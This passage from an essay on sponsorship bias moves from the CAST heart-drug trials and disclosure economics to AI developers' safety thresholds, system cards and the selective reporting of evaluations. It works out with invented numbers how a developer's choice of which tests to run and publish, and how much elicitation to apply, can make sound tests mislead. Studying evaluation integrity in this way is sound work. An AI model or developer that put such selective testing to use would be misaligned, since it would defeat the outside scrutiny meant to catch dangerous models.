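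He applies this to drug trials. By one estimate, drug companies leave 95% of their phase 1 trials (the earliest trials of a drug in people) unpublished. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that this makes drugs in general look safer than they are, because later researchers judge the likely harms of a new drug partly by what happened with similar ones. If companies published everything, researchers would detect more harms and no fewer benefits. Present practice is therefore worse on scientific grounds, however one weighs harms against benefits. But a company that withholds its phase 1 results breaks no convention, so this isn't bias under Wilholt's definition. Ohnesorge calls it structural industry bias.

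This is a good answer to Reutlinger when one standard is better than another in some respect and worse in none. Wilholt claimed that every choice of method involves a trade-off, and the phase 1 example seems to be a counterexample. But the answer doesn't help when the trade-off is real. If two communities demand 95% and 99% confidence before they call a chemical safe, evidence can show how many mistakes of each kind they make, but not which standard is better.

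### The anti-arrhythmic drugs

Leefmann answers Reutlinger with a case in which the convention itself served the sponsors. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills the patient unless someone shocks the heart. Large studies suggested that 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths were associated with irregular rhythms. Companies developed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would save lives.

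The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that belief by counting deaths. Researchers at 27 centres randomly assigned 1,455 patients to a placebo or to one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide. They stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months, because too many people on the drugs were dying. Of the 730 patients on the drugs, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the placebo (3.0%). Later figures, which cover 1,498 patients, are similar. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). That review also criticizes doctors for since applying the result to heart conditions that CAST didn't study.

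The philosopher Jeremy Howick draws the lesson that doctors shouldn't rely on reasoning about mechanisms when they can run a randomized trial. Bennett Holman, another philosopher, asked how cardiologists had come to rely on the mechanism. The rest of the story comes from Holman's account, which Leefmann accepts for the sake of argument.

Cardiologists had not agreed that extra beats needed treatment. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that they precede sudden death, warned in 1979 that doctors should suppress them "in only a minority of patients". The companies needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which first had to decide what their trials should measure. Counting deaths would be slow and expensive. The alternative was a surrogate endpoint, an easier measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Here it would be the suppression of extra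 beats.

The FDA and the companies organised a conference of experts to settle the question. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist, led the panel of academics, industry representatives and FDA staff, and set the agenda with support from several companies. Most speakers took positions friendly to industry. According to Holman, critics asked several times to discuss whether suppressing extra beats saved lives, and Morganroth used his position to prevent it. The panel backed the surrogate endpoint. The FDA accepted it, although several of its own members acknowledged that suppressing the beats didn't guarantee any benefit to patients.

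After the FDA approved the endpoint, several companies began marketing their upcoming drugs. They published the same study several times in leading journals, handed out reprints to doctors and hired sympathetic researchers to teach cardiology seminars. They also ran "seeding trials", which let selected cardiologists get used to a drug before it went on sale. In some cases they hindered the publication of contrary evidence.

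Some contrary evidence went unpublished for other reasons. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with one patient on the placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. The developers dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993, when the investigators wrote that earlier publication might have given a warning.

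Leefmann calls the result "manufactured certainty", an impression of settled agreement on a question that is still contested. The tobacco industry had spent decades persuading people that a well-supported finding was in doubt. Here the companies benefited from the opposite impression, and a doctor who read the journals would have had little reason to suspect a dispute.

### Leefmann's argument against the evidential account

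Leefmann argues that nobody who ran the approval trials need have made a false claim about evidence. His argument has seven steps:

1. On the evidential account, research is epistemically wrong only if the researchers make a false claim about their evidence.
2. The researchers who ran the approval trials believed, as the profession appeared to, that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths.
3. Given that belief, evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats made it more probable that the drugs helped patients.
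4. The researchers considered the evidence available to them, and studies that supported the belief far outnumbered those against it.
5. They therefore made no false claim about evidential support.
6. But their research was affected by sponsorship bias, which always involves something epistemically wrong.
7. So the evidential account misses an epistemic wrong.

Leefmann argues that it asks too much to say the researchers should have questioned the belief in step 2. Ordinary scientists couldn't see what had happened on the panel, and nobody has time to recheck every assumption of their field. Reutlinger's principle of complete local evidence doesn't require this either.

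A defender of the evidential account can better reply that the fault lay in the panel's claim and the later researchers inherited it. The panel claimed that suppressing extra beats was a reliable sign of benefit to patients, but the evidence for that was inconclusive. Leefmann grants this and adds that the panel didn't properly acknowledge the opposing views.

Leefmann responds that the panel's main job was to choose a standard of evidence. Counting deaths would have delayed the drugs, and if the drugs had worked, some patients would have died waiting. Measuring extra beats was quicker but put future patients at risk if the theory was wrong. Evidence alone can't settle a choice between those dangers, and the panel seems to have offered no ethical argument for its choice. Leefmann also thinks that the ethical fault entails the scientific one, because no one could consistently choose an endpoint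 they believed was unrelated to the drug's benefits. In his view, the evidential account describes only the mistaken belief and so can't distinguish bias from an honest collective error.

Parts of this are unconvincing. Reutlinger set out to say what is wrong with biased research and deliberately left its causes to others, so it is not a serious flaw that his account doesn't identify them. Leefmann also says that the panel had no better grounds for using survival as the endpoint, because nobody knew a mechanism by which the drugs would prolong life. But a randomized trial that counts deaths directly tests whether a drug meant to keep people alive does so, and CAST did this without settling the mechanism.

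The claim that the ethical fault always involves a scientific one is also wrong, as Holman's history shows. People can be unsure whether an endpoint means anything and choose it anyway. Several FDA members apparently said openly that suppressing the beats wasn't enough, and the agency still accepted the endpoint. This undermines one of Leefmann's premises but supports his conclusion. An official who says "the evidence is weak, and we will accept it" has made no false claim about evidence, so the evidential account gives no grounds for faulting her, even if the sponsor arranged for her to face that choice and the drug goes on to kill people.

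The case is equally a problem for Wilholt, because the companies' researchers followed the accepted standard and the critics departed from it. Read literally, his definition would come closer to classing the critics as biased, though they had no sponsor to please. Leefmann responds by appealing to more general rules about how a community should reach agreement. By these rules, the panel should have heard all sides and considered all the relevant evidence, but it didn't. It should also have chosen a standard that reflected the research community's values, above all public health, if it wanted researchers to trust it.

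Leefmann thinks these general rules are more than conventions because they rest on the principle that a claim is more likely to be true if people can confirm it independently from several perspectives. Reutlinger could fairly reply that this principle is about evidence, so Leefmann is defending the social account with an idea from the evidential one. Leefmann prefers the social account but concludes that neither is complete. The evidential account explains many cases well but gives no way to assess the choice of a standard. The social account does, but only if it includes some grounds for criticising conventions.

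### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

In the heart-drug case, the companies at least needed the FDA to accept their endpoint. An AI developer usually sets its own safety thresholds, chooses the measurements used as proxies for danger, and decides whether its model has crossed those thresholds.

OpenAI's indicative threshold for GPT-Rosalind-6, a score of 80%, was a surrogate endpoint in much the same sense. People fear that someone will use the model to make a weapon, but the test measures whether the model can answer questions. Whether the model crossed the threshold depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI chose the more cautious count, but no established convention seems to have required it to. By Wilholt's definition, a less careful company could have used the other count without being biased.

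In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. But it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These statements are compatible, since a model could help a great deal with known weapons and very little with new ones.

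Someone applying the evidential account would ask whether Anthropic's tests support the claim about novel weapons. Someone applying Wilholt's account would also ask why the line falls between known and novel weapons, and how confident the company must be before it says a model is below the line. The answers depend partly on who is harmed by mistakes. A developer bears most of the loss when it withholds a harmless model, but much of the harm from releasing a dangerous one falls on other people.

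The formula for inductive risk shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that R, the harm from releasing a dangerous model, is 99 times W, the loss from withholding a harmless one. Someone who counted all the harm would require more than 99% confidence that the model was harmless before releasing it. A developer that counted only the twentieth of the harm that fell on itself would require about 83%. If the evidence made both of them 91% confident, only the developer would release the model, though neither had misread the data. Real developers surely care about more than their own losses, but outsiders can't tell from a system card how much confidence a developer required.

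Anthropic presents the CB-2 threshold as its own and doesn't claim that a panel of independent experts agreed on it, so it would be unfair to call the judgment manufactured certainty. The risk is that journalists, customers or officials will later repeat that a model is "below the threshold" as though the field had settled where the threshold belongs.

A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Presumably the reasoning is that a company without such a lead would lose ground by pausing while its rivals carried on, and the world would be little safer. This is an argument about inductive risk, since competition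 worsens the consequences of holding back. The argument may be good, but the company weighing it had a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic broke no convention of a research community by changing its policy, and it made the change openly, but readers can now rely less on the next version. Wilholt's more guarded kind of reliance, in which a reader disagrees with a standard but knows which way it is biased, works only while the standard stays the same. By contrast, if a toxicologist dropped the rule about positive controls because her competitors had stopped using them, her colleagues would object.

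### Whether AI evaluation has conventions to break

Wilholt's definition applies only where there is a convention to break, and AI safety testing has few. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Rigor and Reality* that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule). Researchers keep citing benchmarks long after the conditions that made them valid have changed, whereas software developers warn users when an old version is no longer fit for use.

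In one study, researchers interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies base important decisions on evidence such as red teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. One participant couldn't say what difference a good or bad score makes, except that a good score lets a company say its product is okay. Another described how hard it was to get clinical psychiatrists to agree on what counts as harm. The sample can't represent the whole field, because it was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks. The participants had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and people who test for biological or cyber dangers may have more settled practices.

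NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance, AI 800-2, on good practice in automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Because the guidance is voluntary, it can propose conventions but can't create them, much like the German biotechnologists' discussion paper of 2009. If evaluators come to expect one another to follow it, a developer that quietly departs from it to get a better result will be biased under Wilholt's definition.

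Until then, the definition oddly implies that the fewer rules a field has, the harder it is for anyone in it to be biased, so a developer testing a brand-new danger could choose whatever method it liked without counting as biased. Wilholt can soften this by pointing out that his definition includes unwritten standards, and that AI evaluators inherit some from older fields. The clearest is probably the machine-learning rule against training a model on the questions later used to test it. A developer that broke this rule to improve its safety scores would be cheating by almost anyone's standards, and other researchers would feel entitled to stop trusting its results.

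That rule, however, covers only how to run a test after someone has chosen it. Evaluators don't seem to have an equally settled rule about which version of a model to test or how much effort to put into elicitation. It is hard to name a convention that OpenAI would have broken by sending SecureBio only the production version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

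## The case against discounting a study for its sponsor

Reutlinger and Wilholt disagree about what is wrong with biased research, but both give readers some reason to examine a study more closely when an interested party paid for it. On the third view, who paid for a study should not affect a reader's judgment of it once she knows its design, data and analysis, and if she marks it down anyway, she is treating the funder's motive as if it were an error in the study.

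Doctors tend to discount medical trials that industry has paid for. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes an experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 internists the abstracts of three invented trials of invented drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous the trials were and, at random, whether the funder was a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or nobody outside. According to the digest NEJM Clinician, the doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested with them, but they had less confidence in a trial if industry had funded it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) notes that this was true even of large, well-designed trials, which worried Kesselheim and colleagues. Doctors who discount a company's excellent trial of a drug that works may give their patients something worse.

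### Motives and mechanisms

De Melo-Martín (2019) argues in *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* that it is unhelpful to talk about industry bias at all. When sponsorship damages a study, it does so through a particular fault that any study can have, whoever paid for it. In the bisphenol A research, for example, a few publicly funded groups also started with the CD-SD rat, the strain that critics of the industry studies considered insensitive. A critic who alleges only industry bias hasn't said what is wrong with the study, so nobody can check the charge or fix the problem.

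She thinks no research agenda is epistemically correct or incorrect for a particular study. A company may fund research on the questions that suit it and neglect others, but a study doesn't become less accurate because its funder liked the topic. She makes an exception for whole fields, which can be biased if they fail to give a balanced picture of their subject. She thinks biomedical research may be an example because it takes too narrow and individualistic a view of health and disease.

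That exception could matter a good deal for AI. Outsiders have little access to a model before its release, so the developer's choice of topics may be nearly the whole field's choice for that model. By de Melo-Martín's standard, a system card that covers too few dangers might then count as biased, even if every test in it is sound.

Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, takes the argument further by applying the standards of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane calls something a bias only after someone has described how it distorts results, shown that it does so and ruled out other explanations. Small trials tend to report larger effects, for instance, but this may be because their patients are more alike, so Cochrane doesn't treat it as a proven bias. Roig-Loscertales thinks the case against industry funding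 doesn't meet this standard either. In this view, a company that picks a convenient comparison drug has made a legitimate choice and will get an accurate answer, though perhaps not to the question a doctor would ask. Regulators and ethics committees also have to approve the trial before it starts.

His main example is ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease called age-related macular degeneration. Novartis won approval for it with two trials it had sponsored. A publicly funded trial, CATT, later gave the drug to other patients, and its researchers picked out those who would have qualified for each company trial. Novartis evidently hadn't exaggerated the drug's benefit, since the patients who qualified for one trial gained 9.8 letters of visual acuity, compared with 7.2 in the trial itself, and those who qualified for the other gained 10.8, compared with 11.3.

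This is good evidence about ranibizumab, but it is only one drug. The comparison also misses the most likely forms of influence. Roig-Loscertales asks whether a drug does better under industry funding when everything else about the trial stays the same, but the dose, the comparison drug and the outcome measured are exactly what a sponsor can change. His appeal to regulators is weaker than it looks, given that the FDA accepted the suppression of extra heartbeats as a stand-in for survival. And Cochrane's standard for naming a bias is stricter than a reader needs for lowering her confidence. If she knows that results of a certain kind often mislead, she can be wary of the next one without knowing the mechanism. (Roig-Loscertales discloses that he has worked in the pharmaceutical industry. On his own argument, that shouldn't count against him.)

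His argument against flat corrections is stronger. The philosopher Miriam Solomon has proposed ranking industry trials below publicly funded ones and shrinking their results by a fixed factor. Suppose a company's trial finds that a drug is three times as likely as a placebo to relieve pain. With a factor of 2.05, the corrected figure is 3 / 2.05 = 1.46. But the 2.05 comes from research on how often industry trials favour the sponsor, not on how much they exaggerate. A company that tested only very promising drugs would get many favourable results without exaggerating. The correction would also make a drug that raised the chance of relief to 1.5 times that of a placebo look worse than the placebo, since 1.5 / 2.05 = 0.73.

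The painkiller Vioxx is an example of why readers shouldn't dismiss a sponsored trial. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) cites a trial sponsored by the drug's maker, Merck, in which the risk of a heart attack was five times as high on Vioxx as on an older drug, naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The researchers suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protects the heart. Of the 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of the risk to the heart, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

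Sterne says the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face". Anyone who had ignored the trial because Merck paid for it would have missed an excellent warning. But knowing the sponsor and the authors' employers also gave readers a reason to doubt the convenient explanation about naproxen. Sterne, too, wants reviewers to report conflicts of interest and, when most of the evidence comes from one company, to search especially hard for results it left out. He objects to scoring a published trial as less accurate because of who funded it.

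### When a sponsor improves a study

Sponsors often have more money than other researchers, which can pay for larger studies and better methods. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* therefore models a conflict of interest as affecting a study's result in two ways. It can raise the study's quality, making it better at telling effective drugs from useless ones. It can also make a favourable result more likely whether or not the drug works, through faults such as ghostwriting or selective analysis that readers usually can't detect in the published report. A flat discount accounts only for the second effect, and the paper calls this unjust to sponsored studies designed at least as well as any other.

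The paper appeals to Carnap's principle that people should use all the evidence they have. This principle forbids a reader to throw out sponsored studies, but it also forbids her to ignore who sponsored them. What she needs is a comparison of likelihood ratios. If h means that the drug works, e is a favourable result and c is a conflict of interest, then a favourable result from a conflicted study is the stronger evidence when

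P(e | h, c) / P(e | not h, c) > P(e | h, not c) / P(e | not h, not c)

Either side can be larger. The figures below are invented but stay within the limits the paper sets. They assume that 90% of sponsored studies are good, compared with half of the others.

| Study | Favourable result if the drug works | Favourable result if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored, good | 80% | 10% | 8 |
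| Unsponsored, poor | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Unsponsored, quality unknown | 55% | 15% | 3.7 |
| Sponsored, good | 90% | 18% | 5 |
| Sponsored, poor | 50% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Sponsored, quality unknown | 86% | 20% | 4.3 |

With these figures, a reader who knows nothing about the quality of two studies should give slightly more weight to the sponsored one, but only because it is more likely to be good. A flat discount would therefore be a mistake. If she learns that both studies are good, the sponsored one loses that advantage, and she should give it less weight because of the distortion that sponsorship introduces. This is a problem for the third view, which says that the sponsor's name stops mattering once a reader has checked the methods. With other figures the name could count in a study's favour, but there is no general reason for it to be irrelevant.

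The size of the distortion is harder to estimate. The paper cites earlier surveys finding that a conflict of interest makes favourable results 1.3 to 4 times as likely, and calculates that better study quality alone could explain a factor of at most 1.8. Even 1.8 is generous under the paper's assumption that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the treatments tested have significant benefits, because better studies of useless treatments should produce fewer favourable results. But that assumption seems too pessimistic for drugs that have already survived earlier trials. If half of them worked, the difference in quality assumed in the table would make favourable results about 1.2 times as common among sponsored studies. Quality could therefore explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of 4.

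A flat discount is wrong when a sponsored study's result is unfavourable to the sponsor. In the table, a good sponsored study gives an unfavourable result 82% of the time if the drug is useless and 10% if it works, a ratio of 8.2 against the drug. The ratio for a good unsponsored study is only 4.5. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused just 2.1% of requests. By the same reasoning, this finding is, if anything, more believable because OpenAI commissioned the work and would have preferred a higher figure.

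### What developers know

AI developers can contribute more than money to evaluations. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo, that much of the expertise and data needed to build evaluations is in the private sector. Some elicitation methods have to be adapted to each model through repeated trials, so whoever develops them needs extensive access to the model. Evaluators may also need to know a lot about how a test was built to interpret its results.

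If readers ignored every evaluation that a developer sponsored, they would lose most of what the people with the best access have learned, along with SecureBio's warning about the early variant. Developers might also stop paying for tests that nobody would believe. Governments could build more tests themselves, and the memo favours this where the work requires classified information, as it might for detailed instructions on making advanced biological weapons. But it warns that government development is expensive and does little to encourage other evaluators.

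These are good reasons not to exclude sponsored tests, but a reader can use a test and still give it less weight because of its sponsor. Expertise can even make the problem worse, because the people who know a model best are also best able to choose a test it will pass.

Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that companies may favour themselves when they develop or interpret evaluations, and that outside evaluators who depend on those companies for business have a similar incentive. They would first work out who is capable of developing a test, then compare the candidates' speed and independence. If a capable developer's interests conflict with the public's, they ask whether a public body could tell that the test didn't work, and how long that would take. For some biological and cyber risks, they suggest funding several outside groups and possibly also requiring companies to develop tests that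 others can verify.

### What a reader of a system card knows

Verification matters because the third view applies only "once design, data and analysis are known". Let D be everything the reader knows about how a study was done. The sponsor's identity, S, is redundant if the reported result E would be just as probable with or without it, whether the hypothesis H is true or false:

P(E | H, D, S) = P(E | H, D)
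P(E | not H, D, S) = P(E | not H, D)

These equations may not hold if the sponsor could have influenced the result in a way that D doesn't cover. The doctor who wrote the NEJM post defended the sceptical internists on roughly these grounds. The journal's editor had said that doctors should judge a trial by its full report. The doctor replied that even an eight-page article can't record every decision, and that a randomised, blinded trial may look excellent even if someone has replaced its main outcome with a more flattering one.

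A reader of a system card sometimes knows enough to judge a result without discounting it for its sponsor. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so if OpenAI publishes a test of that model in full, outsiders can repeat it instead of relying on the company's account. For GPT-Rosalind-6, the scores under both ways of counting refusals are public, so a reader can use the rule she thinks right, regardless of which one OpenAI preferred. SecureBio's refusal rates are similarly useful because the report says which safeguards each variant had. In these last two cases, however, the reader can assess only the scoring rule or the version tested, and still has to trust that the testers ran the test properly.

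She knows much less about Bio-Probe, which has unpublished experiments, or about METR's redacted study of AI research at Anthropic. In both cases, she can reasonably consider who chose or removed the material.

Elicitation is a more common difficulty, because a system card can describe only roughly how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. This matters most when a model scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge, since too little effort could explain a low score but not a high one. The condition is therefore easier to meet when a developer reports that its model is dangerous than when it reports that the model is safe.

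As one possible remedy, Thurnherr and colleagues mention requiring developers to register certain internal safety evaluations in advance. Outsiders could then compare the published test with the planned one. Without a register, a reader may know every detail of a published test but not whether the developer ran another and left it out.

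## How individually sound tests can mislead when the sponsor selects them

A developer can change what its published results are worth without altering any of them. Suppose a system card reports that a model passed three safety tests. The tests are sound, the testers ran them properly, and the report is accurate. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5, and the results are independent given which kind of model it is. The reader starts at even odds that the model is safe. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples in this section, are invented.)

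How confident she should be after reading the card depends on the selection rule, the stated or hidden procedure that determined which tests the developer ran and which results it published.

### Three passes out of how many?

In the simplest case, the developer chose the three tests in advance, ran no others and would have published a failure. A safe model passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, and a dangerous one with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. The likelihood ratio is 0.857 / 0.125 = 6.86, so the reader should be 87% confident that the model is safe.

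Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and published any three passes. The developer can publish the card whenever the model passes at least three of the ten. A safe model almost always does, but a dangerous model usually does too, since it passes five on average. A dangerous model has 1,024 equally likely patterns of passes and failures, and only 56 of them have fewer than three passes, so it leads to the same card with probability 968 / 1,024, or 0.945. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the card should raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe only from 50% to 51%.

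Finally, suppose the developer ran ten tests and would have published every pass. If it published three passes, the other seven tests were failures. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The ten results multiply the odds by 1.9³ × 0.1⁷, or about 0.0000007, so the probability that the model is safe is below one in a million.

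| Selection rule | Chance of this card if the model is safe | Chance of this card if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that it is safe, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests fixed in advance | 0.857 | 0.125 | 6.86 | 87% |
| Ten run, any three passes shown | over 0.999 | 0.945 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ten run, every pass shown | 0.00000008 | 0.117 | 0.0000007 | under 0.0001% |

The card could be identical in all three cases. A reader who checked each test would find no errors and could still be very wrong about the model.

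Hiding even a few tests matters, because the first few account for most of the drop in how confident a reader should be. If a developer ran four tests and showed any three passes, the reader should be 76% confident. With five tests the figure is 67%, and with six it is 60%.

The example assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of a single model rarely are. If all ten tests always agreed, the developer would have no failures to hide among the passes. But three passes would then provide no more evidence than one, and the reader should be only 66% confident even if the developer had published all ten results. Real tests probably fall between full independence and full agreement.

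Reutlinger's principle of complete local evidence may extend to a series of studies on the same subject, so he could object to a developer that hid seven results. He would have more trouble objecting to a developer that reported all its results.

### Tests in the wrong places

Suppose a dangerous model is dangerous in exactly one of ten areas, such as biology or hacking. A test in that area catches the danger 90% of the time, and tests in the other nine find nothing. Safe models pass every test. The developer tests a model in three areas, the model passes all three tests, and the developer publishes all three results.

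Since safe models always pass, the reader only has to work out how often a dangerous one would:

P(passes every test if dangerous) = 1 − 0.9 × P(the tests include the dangerous area)

If the developer picked the three areas at random, they include the dangerous one 30% of the time, so a dangerous model passes with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73. A reader who started at even odds should then be 58% confident (1 / 1.73) that the model is safe. If the developer knew which area was dangerous and avoided it, a dangerous model always passes, and she should stay at 50%. If the developer tested all ten areas, a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time, and she should be 91% confident.

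This developer has satisfied complete local evidence, whichever way it chose the three areas, because it reported everything it found.

A developer may also skew the selection without meaning to. It might test the areas where it has experts and good test sets, and these might also be the areas where its engineers have already fixed the problems. The results would then mislead readers as much as if the developer had deliberately avoided testing the dangerous areas.

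But selection can work in the reader's favour too. Suppose the person picking the three areas wants to find any danger and knows which area it would be in. The three tests would then always cover that area, so a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, and a pass would raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe to 91%, as high as testing all ten areas would. Three tests can therefore be uninformative or as informative as ten, depending on what the person who picked them knew and wanted. Developers often know the most about where to look, but they also benefit from finding nothing.

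### What silence tells a reader

If the developer would have published every pass, readers can infer that the seven missing results were failures. Two economists showed in 1981 that buyers who reason this way can force a seller to reveal everything.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He can say as little as he likes but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee. If he says there are at least six apples, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said at least seven and got a better price. By the same reasoning, if he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does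 best to state the true number.

The argument doesn't rely on competition or reputation, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist who deals with the buyer only once. A law that forces the seller to disclose the number would therefore add nothing to a law against lying.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Each salesman can always reveal everything, so none will accept a lower estimate of his product than full disclosure would produce. The buyer therefore underestimates no product. If she understands the salesman's motives, she also can't overestimate products on average, so she can't overestimate any of them. Each salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to her. In equilibrium, she shows "extreme skepticism" and treats anything he withholds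 as bad news.

If these results applied to system cards, the selection of tests would hardly be a problem. Readers would assume the worst about every gap, and developers would fill the gaps to avoid it. But the results need several conditions:

- The seller knows the quality of the product.
- He can communicate it cheaply.
- Buyers can cheaply check what he says.
- Buyers know what he could have disclosed, and draw the right conclusion when he doesn't.

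Grossman acknowledges that these assumptions are restrictive. A doctor could truthfully call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify it, partly because "best" is too vague. He could describe his contribution to the study of ulcers in detail, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. A developer's claim to have tested its model thoroughly is vague in the same way, and the full records of its tests might be as hard to follow as the doctor's research.

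For system cards, the most important assumption in Milgrom's result is that the buyer can verify both the data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests dropping this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he doesn't pursue the idea. A reader of a system card is in that position, because she can count only the published tests.

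A developer's silence about a danger is weaker evidence of a failed test when the reader doesn't know whether the test was run. Suppose a safe model always passes a test for a particular danger, and a dangerous one fails it 90% of the time. The developer publishes a pass but says nothing about a failure, and its model card doesn't mention the danger. The reader starts out 50% confident that the model is safe. If she knows that the developer ran the test, silence proves that the model is dangerous. If she thinks there was a 50% chance that it ran the test, her confidence falls to 34%. If she thinks the chance was only 10%, her confidence falls only to 48%, because she would expect silence from nearly every developer.

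This gives a developer that got a bad result an incentive to let readers believe it never ran the test. A developer that expects a bad result may decide not to run the test, so that it has nothing to disclose. Grossman's argument doesn't apply to that second developer because it assumes the seller already knows the quality of what it is selling. Pressure to publish every result can therefore lead developers to be selective about which tests they run.

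Silence can also have innocent causes. Theodore To (2005) and a co-author studied cases where the audience has some information of its own, and found that the weakest of those with good news have the most reason to announce it. Announcing good news can therefore look bad, so some people keep quiet. They tested this idea by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses. A developer with an excellent reputation might likewise not report that its model passed an easy test. The study suggests that it helps if a third party discloses the news, or if a rule requires everyone to disclose it, because then nobody looks too eager.

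### When the best results are worth more than random ones

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data. He showed that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable results and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. She can learn a good deal from this upper limit if the results are numerical scores, but nothing if they are simple passes and failures, because a pass is already the highest result.

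*Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), by the economists Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of results picked at random. Which set is more informative depends on the shape of the random errors. When the errors follow the normal bell curve, the selected results are more informative.

Suppose each test gives a score equal to the model's true safety plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one point. A single random score is right on average, with a typical error of one point. The highest of ten scores is too high by 1.54 points on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A reader who knows that she is looking at the highest of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than a random score would have given her, because the highest score depends on all ten tests rather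 than just one.

If the errors are lopsided, so that a model occasionally gets a very high score by luck, the result can reverse. With the exponential distribution, a common example, the best of ten scores has a standard deviation about 24% larger than that of a single score.

Neither result justifies withholding scores, because a reader who sees all ten does better still. With normal errors, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A selected score can be more informative than a random one, but only if the reader knows how many tests the developer ran. The right correction is 0.85 points for the best of three but 2.51 for the best of 100. If she mistakes the selected score for a single random one, she will overrate the model by the full correction.

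### Funding researchers whose methods suit the sponsor

A sponsor can also select researchers. The companies that made the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats gained from a testing method that didn't count deaths. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone to spread this method, because some cardiologists already used it. Drug companies arranged for one researcher, Joel Morganroth, to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. His views on method were the same before he worked with industry as afterwards. Another researcher, Robert Winkle, lost his industry contracts after he noticed possibly deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously.

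Holman and Bruner built a computer model to see whether this kind of selection could mislead a whole field by itself. In each simulated community, 20 researchers choose between giving patients a drug and leaving them untreated. The drug is the worse option, succeeding 45% of the time compared with 50% for no treatment. In each round, the researchers try the option they think is better, share results with colleagues and update their beliefs using Bayes' theorem.

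The researchers run different numbers of trials each round, between 50 and 100, and differ slightly in how they decide what counts as a success, so the same drug looks better to some than to others. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy her.

The sponsor then funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's effectiveness by some margin, such as three percentage points. Funding lets these researchers run more trials, perhaps 20 or 100 extra a round, but it doesn't change their beliefs or methods. They still gain influence, because they supply more of the field's data and train more of its newcomers.

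Even modest funding made the communities noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because the sponsor then had nobody to favour. Using different methods did some harm even without a sponsor, because a few misleading methods could spread by chance.

An independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers also made things worse. If it required 75 trials a round, a researcher who could run only 60 on her own would qualify once the sponsor paid for 20 more. She would then get money from both, and the sponsor's preferred method would spread faster. Communities did much better when the independent funder didn't count trials the sponsor had paid for.

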